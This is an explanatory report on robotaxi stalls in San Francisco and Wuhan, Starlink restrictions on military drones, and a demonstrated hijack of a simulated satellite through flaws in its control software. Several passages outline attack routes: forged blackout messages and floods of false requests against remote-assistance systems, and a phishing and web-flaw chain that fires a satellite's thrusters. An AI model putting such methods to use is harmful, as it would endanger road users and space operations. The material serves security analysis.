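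In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, call for extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. Cummings also wants the federal government to make companies keep backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

Waymo replied at the hearing that it had not cancelled trips immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. PG&E's forecasts of when the power would return had also been too optimistic. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, took "full responsibility for the communication gaps", and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes him admitting that "we did not perform well". In its filing a month earlier, Waymo had told the state regulator that the event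 raised no safety or reliability issues to address in that proceeding.

Koopman has the better argument. Waymo could have stopped taking new bookings while its cars finished their trips. By its own timeline, it took 55 minutes to suspend service after the requests surged. If the cars were still coping at noon, as Waymo maintains, suspending service then would have been harder to justify. But Carroll remembers problems with the fleet starting "almost immediately".

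Waymo has since added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights, and says it stays in contact with the city during large events. It can also tell its cars that a region is blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that cars that receive this message "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at a dark light, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

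The regional message is the most useful of these changes because it prevents the requests, whereas extra agents would only answer them faster. But a car may not receive the message if the blackout has also shut down the local masts. After an earthquake, cars might request help with rubble, cracked roads and people walking in the street. A message about the power cut would not prevent those requests, so the queue could form again.

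### What stopped the cars in Wuhan

Police in Wuhan began receiving calls at 8.57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, had stopped in the road, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a video in which a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes cars standing with their hazard lights flashing in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads.

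Police reported no injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis. One robotaxi stopped on an elevated part of the city's Third Ring Road with a passenger, Lu Guanggu, inside. Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that Lu's calls to customer service went unanswered and that after about 30 minutes he received an automated message citing a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was rushing past. His trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

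People have offered three main explanations:

| Explanation | Who gave it | What supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link between the cars and the back end failed | Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University; Baidu's message to Lu | Many cars stopped at about the same time | Which part of the link failed, and why |
| Baidu's cloud system failed | Chinese news reports | One fault there could affect cars all over the city | What went wrong; the reports cite no investigation |
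| The cars made a built-in safety stop | An unnamed industry insider | They stopped with hazard lights on, and Lu's car could still drive | What triggered the stop |

All three could be true. A fault in the back end could have broken the connection, and the cars could have responded by stopping, as their designers intended. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, presents the lost connection and the safety stop as fact but gives no source.

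One passenger reached customer service within seconds through the car's emergency button, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). That car evidently still had some connection, which points to a problem in Baidu's own systems rather than a complete failure of the mobile network. The evidence is thin, though, because another passenger said the button repeatedly cut him off. Lu's car pulled off the main carriageway once the emergency system responded, which suggests that it had been able to move all along.

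The only official finding on the cause is the police's preliminary one, a "system failure", which is vague enough to fit every explanation in the table. A Wuhan transport official said in April that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. By September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

### China's permit freeze and new standard

*China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in The Star, reported in April that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, which kept companies from adding robotaxis, starting new trials or expanding to more cities. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*.

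In July, Bloomberg reported that some cities had started issuing permits again after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June. One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). This second report makes the freeze more credible, but it also relied on unnamed sources, and the ministries answered neither request for comment, so the freeze has not been officially confirmed.

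Baidu's customer service confirmed on 1 April that Apollo Go had suspended its service throughout Wuhan. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that the cars were taking passengers again in three districts by early August.

China has also adopted a mandatory safety standard for self-driving cars, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers when a car must start a manoeuvre to reduce risk and how it must carry it out, according to 内蒙古新闻网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). Under a June draft, according to 凤凰网's commentary, a car would have to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote help with its own systems and could not leave the problem to a remote agent. A car that waits in a junction for an agent's answer would seem to fall short of that requirement.

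### Safe for one car, dangerous for a fleet

Stopping is usually sensible when a robotaxi's software cannot determine how to proceed. A stationary car will not run anyone over, and on a quiet street other drivers can go round it while it waits for help. But stopping in a lane on a fast elevated road is dangerous even if only one car does it, as the collisions in Wuhan showed.

A fleet adds a further danger, because its cars can all stop for the same reason. Each car's software judges the risk around that car and takes no account of how many others have stopped. Suppose an ambulance has to pass through 20 junctions, and stopped robotaxis are scattered among the city's junctions at random:

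| Junctions with a stopped robotaxi | Chance that the ambulance meets at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% |
| 1 in 10 | 88% |

An ambulance can get past most stopped cars, but heavy traffic during a blackout leaves less room to pass and slows the crews who collect stranded cars.

Engineers call the state a self-driving car should reach when it cannot continue its trip a "minimal risk condition." Smith has argued for years that the industry's main standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. He thinks a car that would pause in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not pause, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation that still depends on a person to take over.

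A better fallback would be for the car to leave traffic before stopping, by pulling over or taking the next exit at low speed. A car that can't interpret its surroundings correctly could hit something on the way. But Waymo's cars had already crossed thousands of dark traffic lights, and Lu's car was able to leave the carriageway, so many of these cars could probably have moved to a better place. The same problem occurs at sea, where the US Navy's uncrewed boats drifted when they lost their satellite link.

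### Who the remote agents are

The blackout raised the question of how much self-driving cars depend on remote agents. None of the seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned would disclose how often its agents help the cars. Regulators need that figure, which corresponds to the 10 per cent in the invented example, to judge whether a company has enough agents.

Waymo is the only one of the seven with remote agents abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Those in the Philippines must hold a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office considers this a safety risk because traffic rules differ. Waymo says it checks every agent's driving and criminal record, and tests them for drugs at hiring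 and afterwards.

Markey's office also criticises the extra tenth of a second of delay on the connection to agents abroad. That delay is trivial for a car stopped at a traffic light that has lost power, because the car can wait many minutes for an agent. As long as the connection holds, the number of agents available in an emergency matters far more than their location.

The inquiry also included questions about cybersecurity standards, but its five published findings do not cover how well the companies protect their remote-assistance systems. Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, to investigate the industry's use of remote staff.

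### Hijacking a car or misleading it

MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) reports that Markey's letter to the companies warned that hostile actors could physically take over a centre abroad and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". Going by the companies' own descriptions, the warning overstates the control that remote operators have. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that only a special team based in the United States could move a stopped Waymo car, and only at a crawl. Tesla's operators can drive a car themselves at low speed, so an intruder there would come closest to hijacking one.

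In most of these fleets, then, an intruder in the remote-assistance system could give a car misleading guidance but could not drive it. To control a car at full speed, the intruder would have to change the car's software, as the researchers did with the Jeep, or take over the update service.

Misleading a car can still be dangerous. The Waymo car that acted on an agent's wrong information illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. An intruder could give the same wrong answer on purpose. SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* reports that security specialists want companies to treat advice to cars as a critical attack surface, as they would direct control. But an intruder would have to wait for a car to send a suitable question, so it would be hard to choose the victim or the time.

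Background checks make Waymo less likely to hire a criminal, but they do not stop someone who steals an honest agent's login or threatens the agent. A company can limit the damage by restricting each account to the requests assigned to it and requiring a second person to approve unusual advice.

Stopping the answers from arriving would be simpler for an attacker. In San Francisco, slow replies alone were enough to leave cars standing in junctions, and an attacker could cause the same delay by flooding the system with false requests or locking agents out of their accounts. The cars' ability to reject bad advice does not protect against this, because a car that receives no answer, or rejects the one it gets, may stay where it is.

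Waymo's remedy for the next blackout also needs protection, because anyone who forged the message that marks a region as blacked out could remove a human check from every car there at once. The harm should be limited because the cars would still stop at dark lights and watch for traffic before crossing. Waymo could reduce it further by requiring two people to approve each message and by having the cars report whether the traffic lights around them are dark.

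## Drones and boats controlled over Starlink

In August 2025, about two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats drifted off California for almost an hour after Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, failed. In February 2026, SpaceX deliberately cut Russian drones off from Starlink. In October, Ukrainian drones began losing their connection whenever they flew too fast.

### Two dozen boats adrift

The Navy is developing these boats, which look like speedboats without seats, for a possible conflict with China. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters story that draws on internal Navy documents, describes the outage as global. heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* reports that it affected parts of North America on 18 August. The difference hardly mattered to the Navy because all the boats relied on the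 same service.

Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites and can lose dozens without most users noticing, because terminals routinely switch between satellites. But the satellites share ground systems and software. SpaceX blamed the software that runs its core network for a worldwide outage on 24 July 2025. Having more satellites doesn't protect against that kind of fault, so Starlink was a single point of failure, a component whose loss stops everything that depends on it.

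A boat needs satellite navigation and an engine to hold its position, but not Starlink. The Navy has not explained why its boats drifted. A one-knot current carries a boat about 1.9 km in an hour, which is usually harmless in open water but could run it aground near a coast.

Four months earlier, Starlink had struggled when the Navy tested boats and flying drones together. Navy officials wrote in a safety report that "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load", according to Marine Link. Terminals close together share the satellites' capacity for that area, so a connection that works well for one boat may be too slow for a fleet. With invented numbers:

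- one boat with four cameras, each sending 3 megabits a second: 12 megabits a second
- 24 such boats: 24 × 12 = 288 megabits a second
- 24 boats that study the pictures on board and send only short reports of 0.05 megabits a second: 1.2 megabits a second

Besides Starlink, the officials found fault with radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. An operator can relieve an overload by sending less data, but that does not help in an outage.

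### How SpaceX cut off Russian drones

A Russian operator could use a Starlink terminal on a drone to steer it by live video to targets 50 to 250 km behind the front, according to The Insider's *No connection*. Such drones are hard to jam, partly because the terminal's antenna faces the sky and most jammers are on the ground. On 27 January 2026, a drone reportedly controlled this way hit a passenger train in Ukraine's Kharkiv region and killed six people, one of them a soldier.

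Starlink does not work over Russia. Russian forces obtained terminals through other countries, opened accounts there in other people's names and used the terminals over Ukraine. Ukraine's army also depended on Starlink, so SpaceX could not simply switch off the service over Ukraine and needed a way to tell the two sides' terminals apart.

SpaceX and Ukraine began with a speed limit, which was in force by 31 January. The network has to know where a terminal is to aim a radio beam at it, so it can also work out how fast the terminal is moving. A terminal in a trench stays connected, while one on a fast drone loses its link. Ukraine's own drones lost theirs too. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence adviser known as "Flash", apologised to the units affected and called the limit a temporary emergency measure, according to Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?*

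Reports put the limit at different speeds, most often 90 or 75 km/h. The Insider gives 90 km/h for the emergency measure. In Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), Kirill Lyukov, who heads the drone department at a Ukrainian charity, says a further restriction, imposed after the Russians had lost access, disconnected terminals whose average speed exceeded about 70 km/h. Beskrestnov gives a similar figure, 43 mph (69 km/h), in Cook's *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield* (2026). Most likely, 90 km/h was the first limit and SpaceX later lowered it to roughly 70 to 75 km/h. The figures are all approximate because operators infer the limit from the speed at which they lose the link.

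The second measure was a list of approved terminals. Each terminal has its own identity, which SpaceX can recognise when the terminal connects. Soldiers registered theirs through DELTA, the Ukrainian army's battle management system, and civilians and companies used public service centres or a government website. SpaceX then refused service in Ukraine to terminals not on the list. Russian troops reported mass failures on 5 February, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026).

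| | Speed limit | Approved-terminal list |
|---|---|---|
| What SpaceX checks | How fast the terminal is moving | Whether Ukraine has registered it |
| What it stops | Fast drones | Every unregistered terminal, moving or not |
| Harm to Ukraine | Its fast drones also lose the link, unless SpaceX exempts them | Units that register late lose service |
| Way round it | Fly slowly | Get a Ukrainian to register the terminal |

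Registration was difficult because Ukraine did not know which Starlink terminals it had. Only half of the roughly 200,000 in the country had come through official channels. Many units had bought their own, and some soldiers were reluctant to report them for fear of losing them.

The list also cannot show who is holding a terminal. A Russian channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations by Ukrainians who had sold the use of their names. Ukrainian officials said Russians were blackmailing the families of prisoners of war into registering terminals. Ukrainian hackers set up a fake registration service and collected the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals and almost $6,000 in fees.

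The two measures work best together, because the speed limit on ordinary accounts still prevents a terminal registered under a false name from guiding a fast drone. Neither measure affects Russian drones that connect to Ukraine's mobile networks with local SIM cards.

### What the February measures achieved

The best evidence of an effect concerns the drones. Rubikon, a Russian drone organisation, had regularly published videos of strikes deep behind Ukrainian lines, but The Insider found none from the start of February onwards. Ukrainian soldiers noticed that Molniya drones had stopped attacking supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Rubikon might have stopped publishing videos for other reasons, but pro-war Russian bloggers also complained of "chaos" and lost video feeds. They had little reason to exaggerate Ukraine's success.

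The effect on the ground war is less certain. Ukraine's general staff counted 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 a day from 2 to 8 February. But 1 February was unusual, since the average for January and February was about 180 a day. The number had also fallen by 2 February, three days before Russian troops reported mass failures.

By one calculation, Ukraine then retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week. A more cautious estimate, which covers only part of the area, is 49 square kilometres. NATO officials credited the Starlink shutdown. It probably helped, but Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area. Russia's deputy defence minister said the loss of Starlink had not affected his drone troops, but the same Russian bloggers dismissed his claim as public relations.

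Russian troops went back to radios, field telephones and cables, and some raised money for Gazprom's Yamal satellite service. Yamal's satellites are geostationary, so the delay is longer than with Starlink. The service's large dishes also help Ukrainian drone crews find command posts.

### A speed limit for Ukraine

The February limit had not applied to Ukraine's fastest drones because they used Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments and armed forces. Starshield, whose largest customer is the Pentagon, runs over the Starlink constellation and adds stronger encryption. According to Lyukov, Ukraine's military users had special accounts that identified them and exempted them from the limit.

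On 14 October, the drones began losing their links in flight. *Ukraine's Drones Were Hit by a 10-Day Starlink Speed Limit*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, gives the times for that first day. Operators had previously reported stable connections at nearly 470 km/h.

| Date in 2026 | Ukrainian account | American or company account |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Links fail above 60 km/h from 1.43 a.m., and above 161 km/h by 8.13 p.m. | Musk says the US military and the president control the military service |
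| 15 October | Links work up to 160 km/h | A senior US official denies that the president asked for a limit |
| 23 October | The limit remains | President Trump says Musk has lifted it |
| 24 October | Normal speeds are back | |
| 12 November | The 161 km/h limit has returned along the whole front and in occupied territory | SpaceX says "There has been no change" |
| 16 November | The limit remains | Trump says "I haven't heard that" |
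| 27 November | The limit applies only over occupied territory | |

At first, units reported losing the link at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h. Ukrainian analysts later found that the network took two or three minutes to disconnect a drone flying too fast. A drone that passed 60 km/h soon after take-off could therefore be flying much faster when its link failed. At 200 km/h, it would travel 10 km in three minutes.

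The same delay may have inflated the figures of 70 to 75 km/h for ordinary terminals. If so, SpaceX may only have removed the exemption for Ukraine's military on 14 October, rather than written a new rule for it.

### Who gave the order

Reuters reported that the order came from inside the White House (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). Two US officials and a Western official said Defense Department leaders had received a message that Ukraine's service needed to be slowed, but they did not say who had made the decision or who carried it out. A senior Ukrainian official said the Americans had told Kyiv that it was a White House decision.

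A senior US official replied that "No such request was ever made by the president". This denial does not cover other White House officials, and the White House did not answer questions about them. The White House also called the disruption a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026).

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so any limit on speed is up to the military or the president. But *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that Musk himself had ordered the slowdown, according to Altman's *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin* (2026). Trump also credited Musk with lifting the limit. These accounts could all be true if the White House asked for the slowdown and Musk passed the request on to his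 staff. The public evidence does not show whose idea it was.

In a further explanation a few days later, Musk accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms of service by using the civilian system for lethal attacks, and said SpaceX had closed this "loophole". Beskrestnov called the remark "very strange", because ordinary Starlink is already too restricted for strikes beyond the immediate front line. A rule for civilian accounts would also not explain why the military service slowed down.

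A technical fault is the least convincing explanation. The limit of 161 km/h equals 100 mph, and faults rarely produce round numbers. If the Ukrainian account from late November is right, the limit also followed the boundary of Russian-occupied territory. Lyukov said a software error was possible, but he was speaking within three days of the first failures.

The United States had been pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Trump blamed the attacks for high fuel prices before the November elections. Lyukov suspected that the limit was connected to this, but pointed out that Starshield was never available over Russia, so the limit could not protect the refineries. It could still have been a way to pressure Ukraine. Senior Ukrainian officials saw the November limit as pressure during peace talks, according to Katola's *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*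 (2026). US senators Thom Tillis, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have begun separate inquiries into the October restriction.

### What the limit did to missions

Ukraine uses Starshield on strike drones that attack depots, radars and supply routes behind the front. Some of its most-used drones could fly at only half their earlier speed, according to Cook's *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (2026). For a target 200 km away, that means:

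- at 322 km/h: 200 ÷ 322 ≈ 0.62 hours, or 37 minutes
- at 161 km/h: 200 ÷ 161 ≈ 1.24 hours, or 75 minutes

Russian crews then have twice as long to shoot the drone down. Rob Lee, a military analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, said in November that Russia was intercepting more of these drones, but that it was too early to judge the effect on the battlefield. Two weeks later, two Ukrainian military sources described heavy losses and cancelled missions (Myronyshena, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, 2026). The drones affected include the FP-2, which can carry up to 200 kg.

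Ukraine also uses Starshield on interceptors, small drones that crash into incoming Russian ones. On the first day, a Ukrainian official said that even the higher speed limit left the interceptors too slow for Russia's jet-powered drones, according to AsiaOne's *Ukrainian drones are forced to slow down by sudden restrictions* (2026).

The best figures on air defence come from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. According to NV's *Ukraine’s jet-drone interception rate dips to about 74% amid Starshield disruptions*, the share of jet-powered drones that Ukraine shot down fell from 77 per cent to about 74 per cent between 14 and 24 October. For every 1,000 launched:

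- at 77 per cent, 230 get through
- at 74 per cent, 260 get through

That means 13 per cent more drones got through, a modest change for a restriction that supposedly crippled the interceptors. Ukraine's other defences, including F-16 fighter jets, may have made up for part of the loss, so the figures do not show that the interceptors worked nearly as well as before. The institute warns that using F-16s this way uses up scarce missiles and adds to the jets' maintenance problems. The figures also do not prove that the limit caused the fall, since Russian tactics and the weather change from week to week.

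A Ukrainian official made a much stronger claim, that in November every Starshield mission was failing by the third day of the new limit. The institute's figures cover October and all of Ukraine's air defences, so they do not contradict this. But the claim fits poorly with the accounts of Myronyshena's sources, who described heavy losses on some missions and did not say that all had failed.

As the attacks grow, the same small fall in the interception rate lets more drones through. Ukraine's prime minister said Russia was on course to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, 12 times as many as in August. With 6,500 launches, if the rate fell by three percentage points again, about 195 more drones would get through in a month.

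### The same switch for an enemy and an ally

The restriction on Ukraine required no hacking, unlike the 2022 attack that disabled Viasat's modems, which required a working login and a program to wipe the modems' memory. SpaceX can slow a customer's drones by changing what their accounts allow, and can reverse the change just as easily. Stronger encryption, such as Starshield's, can't prevent this, nor can it stop a phone carrier from dropping a machine's traffic.

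Ukraine had itself asked for this kind of control to be used against Russia. In February, SpaceX sorted the terminals in Ukraine by speed and by account, and exempted the Ukrainian military. An operator that can do this can disconnect an ally's drones the same way.

The provider needs some control over who uses its service. If SpaceX could not locate a terminal and refuse it service, anyone who bought or stole one could guide weapons with it. Governments also attach conditions to the weapons they supply. Even before October, Ukraine could not use Starshield against targets inside Russia, according to Hourani's *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack* (2026). Zelensky objects to extending such limits to occupied Ukraine because he says this partly treats that land as no longer Ukrainian.

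Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that Starlink's low cost and wide coverage outweigh the risk of an outage. That is a reasonable judgement for the US Navy, whose government can put pressure on SpaceX. It is less persuasive for Ukraine, which faces deliberate restriction as well as accidental outages and cannot overrule the US government.

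Averre (2026), in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*, compares a satellite connection with a tank. The seller of a tank can withhold spare parts, but the owner of a satellite network decides every day where, when and how the service works. Paying for the service does not remove that control. Germany reportedly funds Ukraine's Starshield contract, which runs until April 2027, but Ukraine still faced limits on the service. Tucker's *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine’s Starlink outage, experts say* (2026) includes an allied complaint, "We naturally insist that it works if we're paying for it."

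Bernstein (2026), in *Space CISOs Sound Alarm on Starlink Disruption in Ukraine*, reported on 3 November that security chiefs from the space industry had called for clear service terms and sovereign control. Clear terms could require advance notice, so a unit could cancel a mission before its drones took off. But a contract cannot restore a connection during an attack, and going to court would take far too long. Sovereign control, in which a country runs its own network or at least decides how its part of one works, would give more protection but cost much more.

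Ukraine has made a start on its own network. Its first communications satellite, OBRIA NANO, went into orbit on 1 October aboard a SpaceX rocket, and its developers announced a successful test on 27 October. Replacing Starlink would take several hundred satellites, according to Fedir Venislavskyi, a Ukrainian member of parliament quoted by heise online. Rough geometry supports him. A satellite at 550 km can serve only users who see it well above the horizon. If the minimum is 25 degrees, it covers about 0.54 per cent of the Earth at any moment:

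- 1 ÷ 0.0054 ≈ 185 satellites to cover the whole Earth once, with no overlap

The real number is higher, because round areas have to overlap to leave no gaps. Ukraine can choose orbits that keep its satellites at its latitude for longer, but they would still spend most of their time over other countries. A handful of satellites could relay short messages as they pass, but not continuous video.

Using several foreign networks is more realistic. *Starlink slowdown makes Ukraine’s Shahed-hunting drone maker rethink air-launched interceptors* (Vivdych, 2026) reports interest in the European operator Eutelsat. *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) points to a planned Canadian constellation with a government contract worth C$2.3 billion. Any alternative currently has "massive drawbacks", according to *Major Ukrainian Arms Maker Rethinking Future Reliance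 On Starlink* (Altman, 2026).

By 1 December, Ukraine's NATO allies also wanted their own workarounds for Starlink, according to Tucker and Lawrence (2026), in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said Ukraine and other European countries could not protect their citizens without access to American satellites.

A drone that can use both an American and a European network is safer, because it loses contact only if both fail or refuse service. Switching entirely to Eutelsat would only transfer the power to disconnect the drones to another company and other governments. A second terminal adds weight and uses power, so carrying two suits boats and large drones better than small interceptors.

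### Drones that need the link less

Ukraine can also build drones that rely less on remote control. One drone battalion told Militarnyi that "sooner or later this day would come" and that some of its systems did not need Starlink. A drone can follow a planned route without a link, and if someone jams satellite navigation, it can find its position by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. Image-recognition software can then keep it pointed at a target. That software has to run on board, because running it on satellites, as SpaceX plans for Starlink's successors, would not help a drone that had lost its link.

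How much human control this costs depends on which tasks the drone takes over:

| What the drone does alone | What it still needs a link for | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Flies a planned route | Finding and choosing a target | Little, if the link returns before the attack |
| Follows a target the operator has chosen | Choosing the target | The chance to call off the attack after the link fails |
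| Finds and chooses a target in a set area | Nothing | The decision about what to hit |

Suppose a drone loses its link 10 km from a target that its operator has already chosen. At 161 km/h, it reaches the target almost four minutes later. If a bus pulls up beside the target in that time, the operator can't see the bus or stop the attack.

Letting the drone choose its own target is riskier still. Imagine a road with 10 military lorries and 90 civilian ones, and software that identifies each kind correctly 95 per cent of the time:

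- military lorries it marks as targets: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- civilian lorries it marks as targets: 90 × 0.05 = 4.5
- share of marked lorries that are civilian: 4.5 ÷ 14 ≈ 32 per cent

An operator watching live video could catch some of these mistakes, but would not necessarily hold back from a strike. The drone that hit the passenger train in January reportedly had a human operator.

The loss of control is smaller for machines that do not attack people. If a Navy boat holds its position or returns to harbour when Starlink fails, a computer makes no decision about force, so there is a strong case for building this behaviour into every boat. An interceptor chases an uncrewed aircraft, so a mistake is less likely to kill someone. But Ukraine also sends helicopters and other crewed aircraft after Russian drones, and an interceptor without a link has to distinguish them from its target by itself.

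For strike drones, a sensible compromise is to let them fly and navigate alone but attack only targets that a person has confirmed. The owner can also set boundaries and a time limit, after which the drone abandons its mission. Confirming a target still requires a brief link, so a jammer or a network operator can still prevent some attacks.

Russia can also build drones that need no communications link, and a speed limit or a list of approved terminals would not stop them.

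## Taking command of a satellite

Everyone who relies on a satellite needs its operator to be the only one who can command it. In August 2025, at Black Hat USA, researchers from the German company VisionSpace showed how an outsider could fire a satellite's thrusters and change its orbit. They attacked real control software, but the satellite was simulated.

### From the control room to the thrusters

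Suppose a satellite has to avoid a piece of debris. An operator at mission control logs in to the control software, often through a web browser, and orders a thruster to fire for a few seconds. The software turns the order into a short message and sends it to a ground station, which transmits it to the satellite. The satellite's radio module passes the message to the flight software on the main computer, which opens the thruster's valve. The satellite then reports its new state, and the control software displays it.

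An outsider could interfere at any of these stages, so a well-protected mission has several checks:

| Stage | Check | What an attacker gains if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Control software | Does the order come from someone entitled to give it? | Orders that look genuine at every later stage |
| Radio link | Does the message carry a valid code, and is it new? | The ability to send orders from another transmitter |
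| Flight software | Is the order well formed and safe to carry out? | The ability to crash the satellite's computer or run programs on it |
| Display | Does the screen match what the satellite reports? | Time, because the operators do not notice |

To check that commands sent over the radio link are genuine, mission control and the satellite usually share a secret key, which they use to protect each command with a code, much as TLS does for internet traffic. Each command also carries a number that never repeats, so an attacker cannot record a genuine command and send it again. Encryption alone hides a command's contents but does not prove who sent it.

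Satellite security has historically focused on encrypting the command link. *Securing the Satellite Software Stack* (Jero, Furgala and colleagues, 2024) argues that satellites need broader protection. Orders from an intruder in the control software carry valid codes, as do orders from an intruder in a robotaxi company's back end.

### The attack on a simulated satellite

VisionSpace's main example was Yamcs, an open-source control program that NASA and Airbus use, according to Red Hot Cyber. The slides for *Burning, Trashing, Spacecraft Crashing* (Olchawa, Starcik and colleagues, 2025) show an attack that began with a deceptive message to an operator. A flaw in Yamcs's web pages then let the attacker's code act through the operator's browser. Because the operator was already logged in, Yamcs accepted the attacker's order as the operator's own.

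Iain Thomson, a journalist at The Register, reports that the order fired the thrusters and that the change of course did not show up immediately on the controller's screen. He and Red Hot Cyber both say that no real satellite was involved.

Even a small push can move a satellite a long way. At 550 km, an orbit takes about 5,740 seconds. If a thruster changes the satellite's speed along its path by 1 metre a second, the satellite ends the orbit out of place by roughly three times that change multiplied by the length of the orbit:

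- 3 × 1 × 5,740 ≈ 17,000 metres, or 17 km

The gap grows by the same amount with every orbit. Operators who notice quickly can steer the satellite back, using some fuel. Until then, other operators may plan their own manoeuvres based on a position it has left. Tracking radars would eventually reveal the new orbit, whatever the operator's screen showed.

In OpenC3 COSMOS, another open-source control program, a similar deceptive message could let the attacker run programs on the control system itself. This is more serious than inserting a single command, because the intruder could stay on that system and watch the operators work.

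VisionSpace's third demonstration bypassed the control room. An attacker with their own ground station sent messages to NASA's Core Flight System (cFS), which many missions use as the basis of their flight software, and made it run the attacker's program. A working check on the radio link should block this attack, but would not have stopped the one on Yamcs.

Thomson also quotes the researchers as saying they could crash the onboard software with "an unauthenticated telephone", and a podcast by N2K repeats this. The researchers almost certainly said "telecommand", the industry's word for a command sent to a spacecraft.

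The slides list flaws in six programs for controlling or running spacecraft:

| Program | Purpose | Flaws | Of which critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamcs 5.8.6 | Ground control | 8 | 1 |
| OpenC3 COSMOS 6.0.0 | Ground control | 7 | 4 |
| NASA Open MCT 3.1.0 | Display of mission data | 3 | 0 |
| NASA AIT-Core 2.5.2 | Commands and telemetry for instruments | 6 | 1 |
| NASA cFS Aquila | Flight software | 4 | 1 |
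| NASA F Prime 3.4.3 | Flight software | 3 | 2 |

Thomson and Red Hot Cyber both give five flaws for Yamcs, but VisionSpace's own slides are the better source.

VisionSpace also found three flaws, all rated "high", in CryptoLib, the NASA software that encrypts the radio link and checks the codes. The slides also list four CryptoLib flaws from a separate write-up of December 2024. One of these could let an attacker bypass the link's protection. Another is called "Spacecraft Hijacking" but is rated only "low" in severity. Ratings also reflect how hard a flaw is to exploit, so a flaw with a drastic outcome can still be rated "low".

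The developers of Yamcs, OpenC3 COSMOS and CryptoLib have since released corrected versions. An operator can install new control software as on any other computer, but must send new flight software over a slow radio link to a machine that nobody can visit. A faulty update could mean losing the satellite, so some operators may reasonably leave a flaw in place if the check on the radio link keeps outsiders away from it.

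The demonstration is strong evidence about the programs but less so about any particular mission, because the attack on Yamcs needed an operator to fall for a message, and a careful mission keeps its control computers away from email and the web. The demonstration also provides little evidence about how open-source programs compare with commercial ones, which fewer people can inspect.

### Why the ground is the easier way in

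VisionSpace reached the simulated thrusters mostly through ordinary office technology. This is consistent with a review by Castanon Remy and colleagues, who concluded that the most effective way to attack a satellite is through the ground segment. They searched for academic papers from 2013 to 2023, chose 518 by title and kept the 87 that dealt closely enough with attacks or defences. They then traced how commands and data move through a space system and where each attack in the papers interferes with that flow.

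The attacks in these papers most often exploited missing authentication and mistakes in how programs allocate memory, neither of which is unique to space systems. Mission control also has the encryption keys and the means to use them, so an intruder there doesn't need their own antenna or a way to break the encryption. The attackers who disabled Viasat's modems in 2022 also got in through a login on the ground, although they didn't interfere with the satellite.

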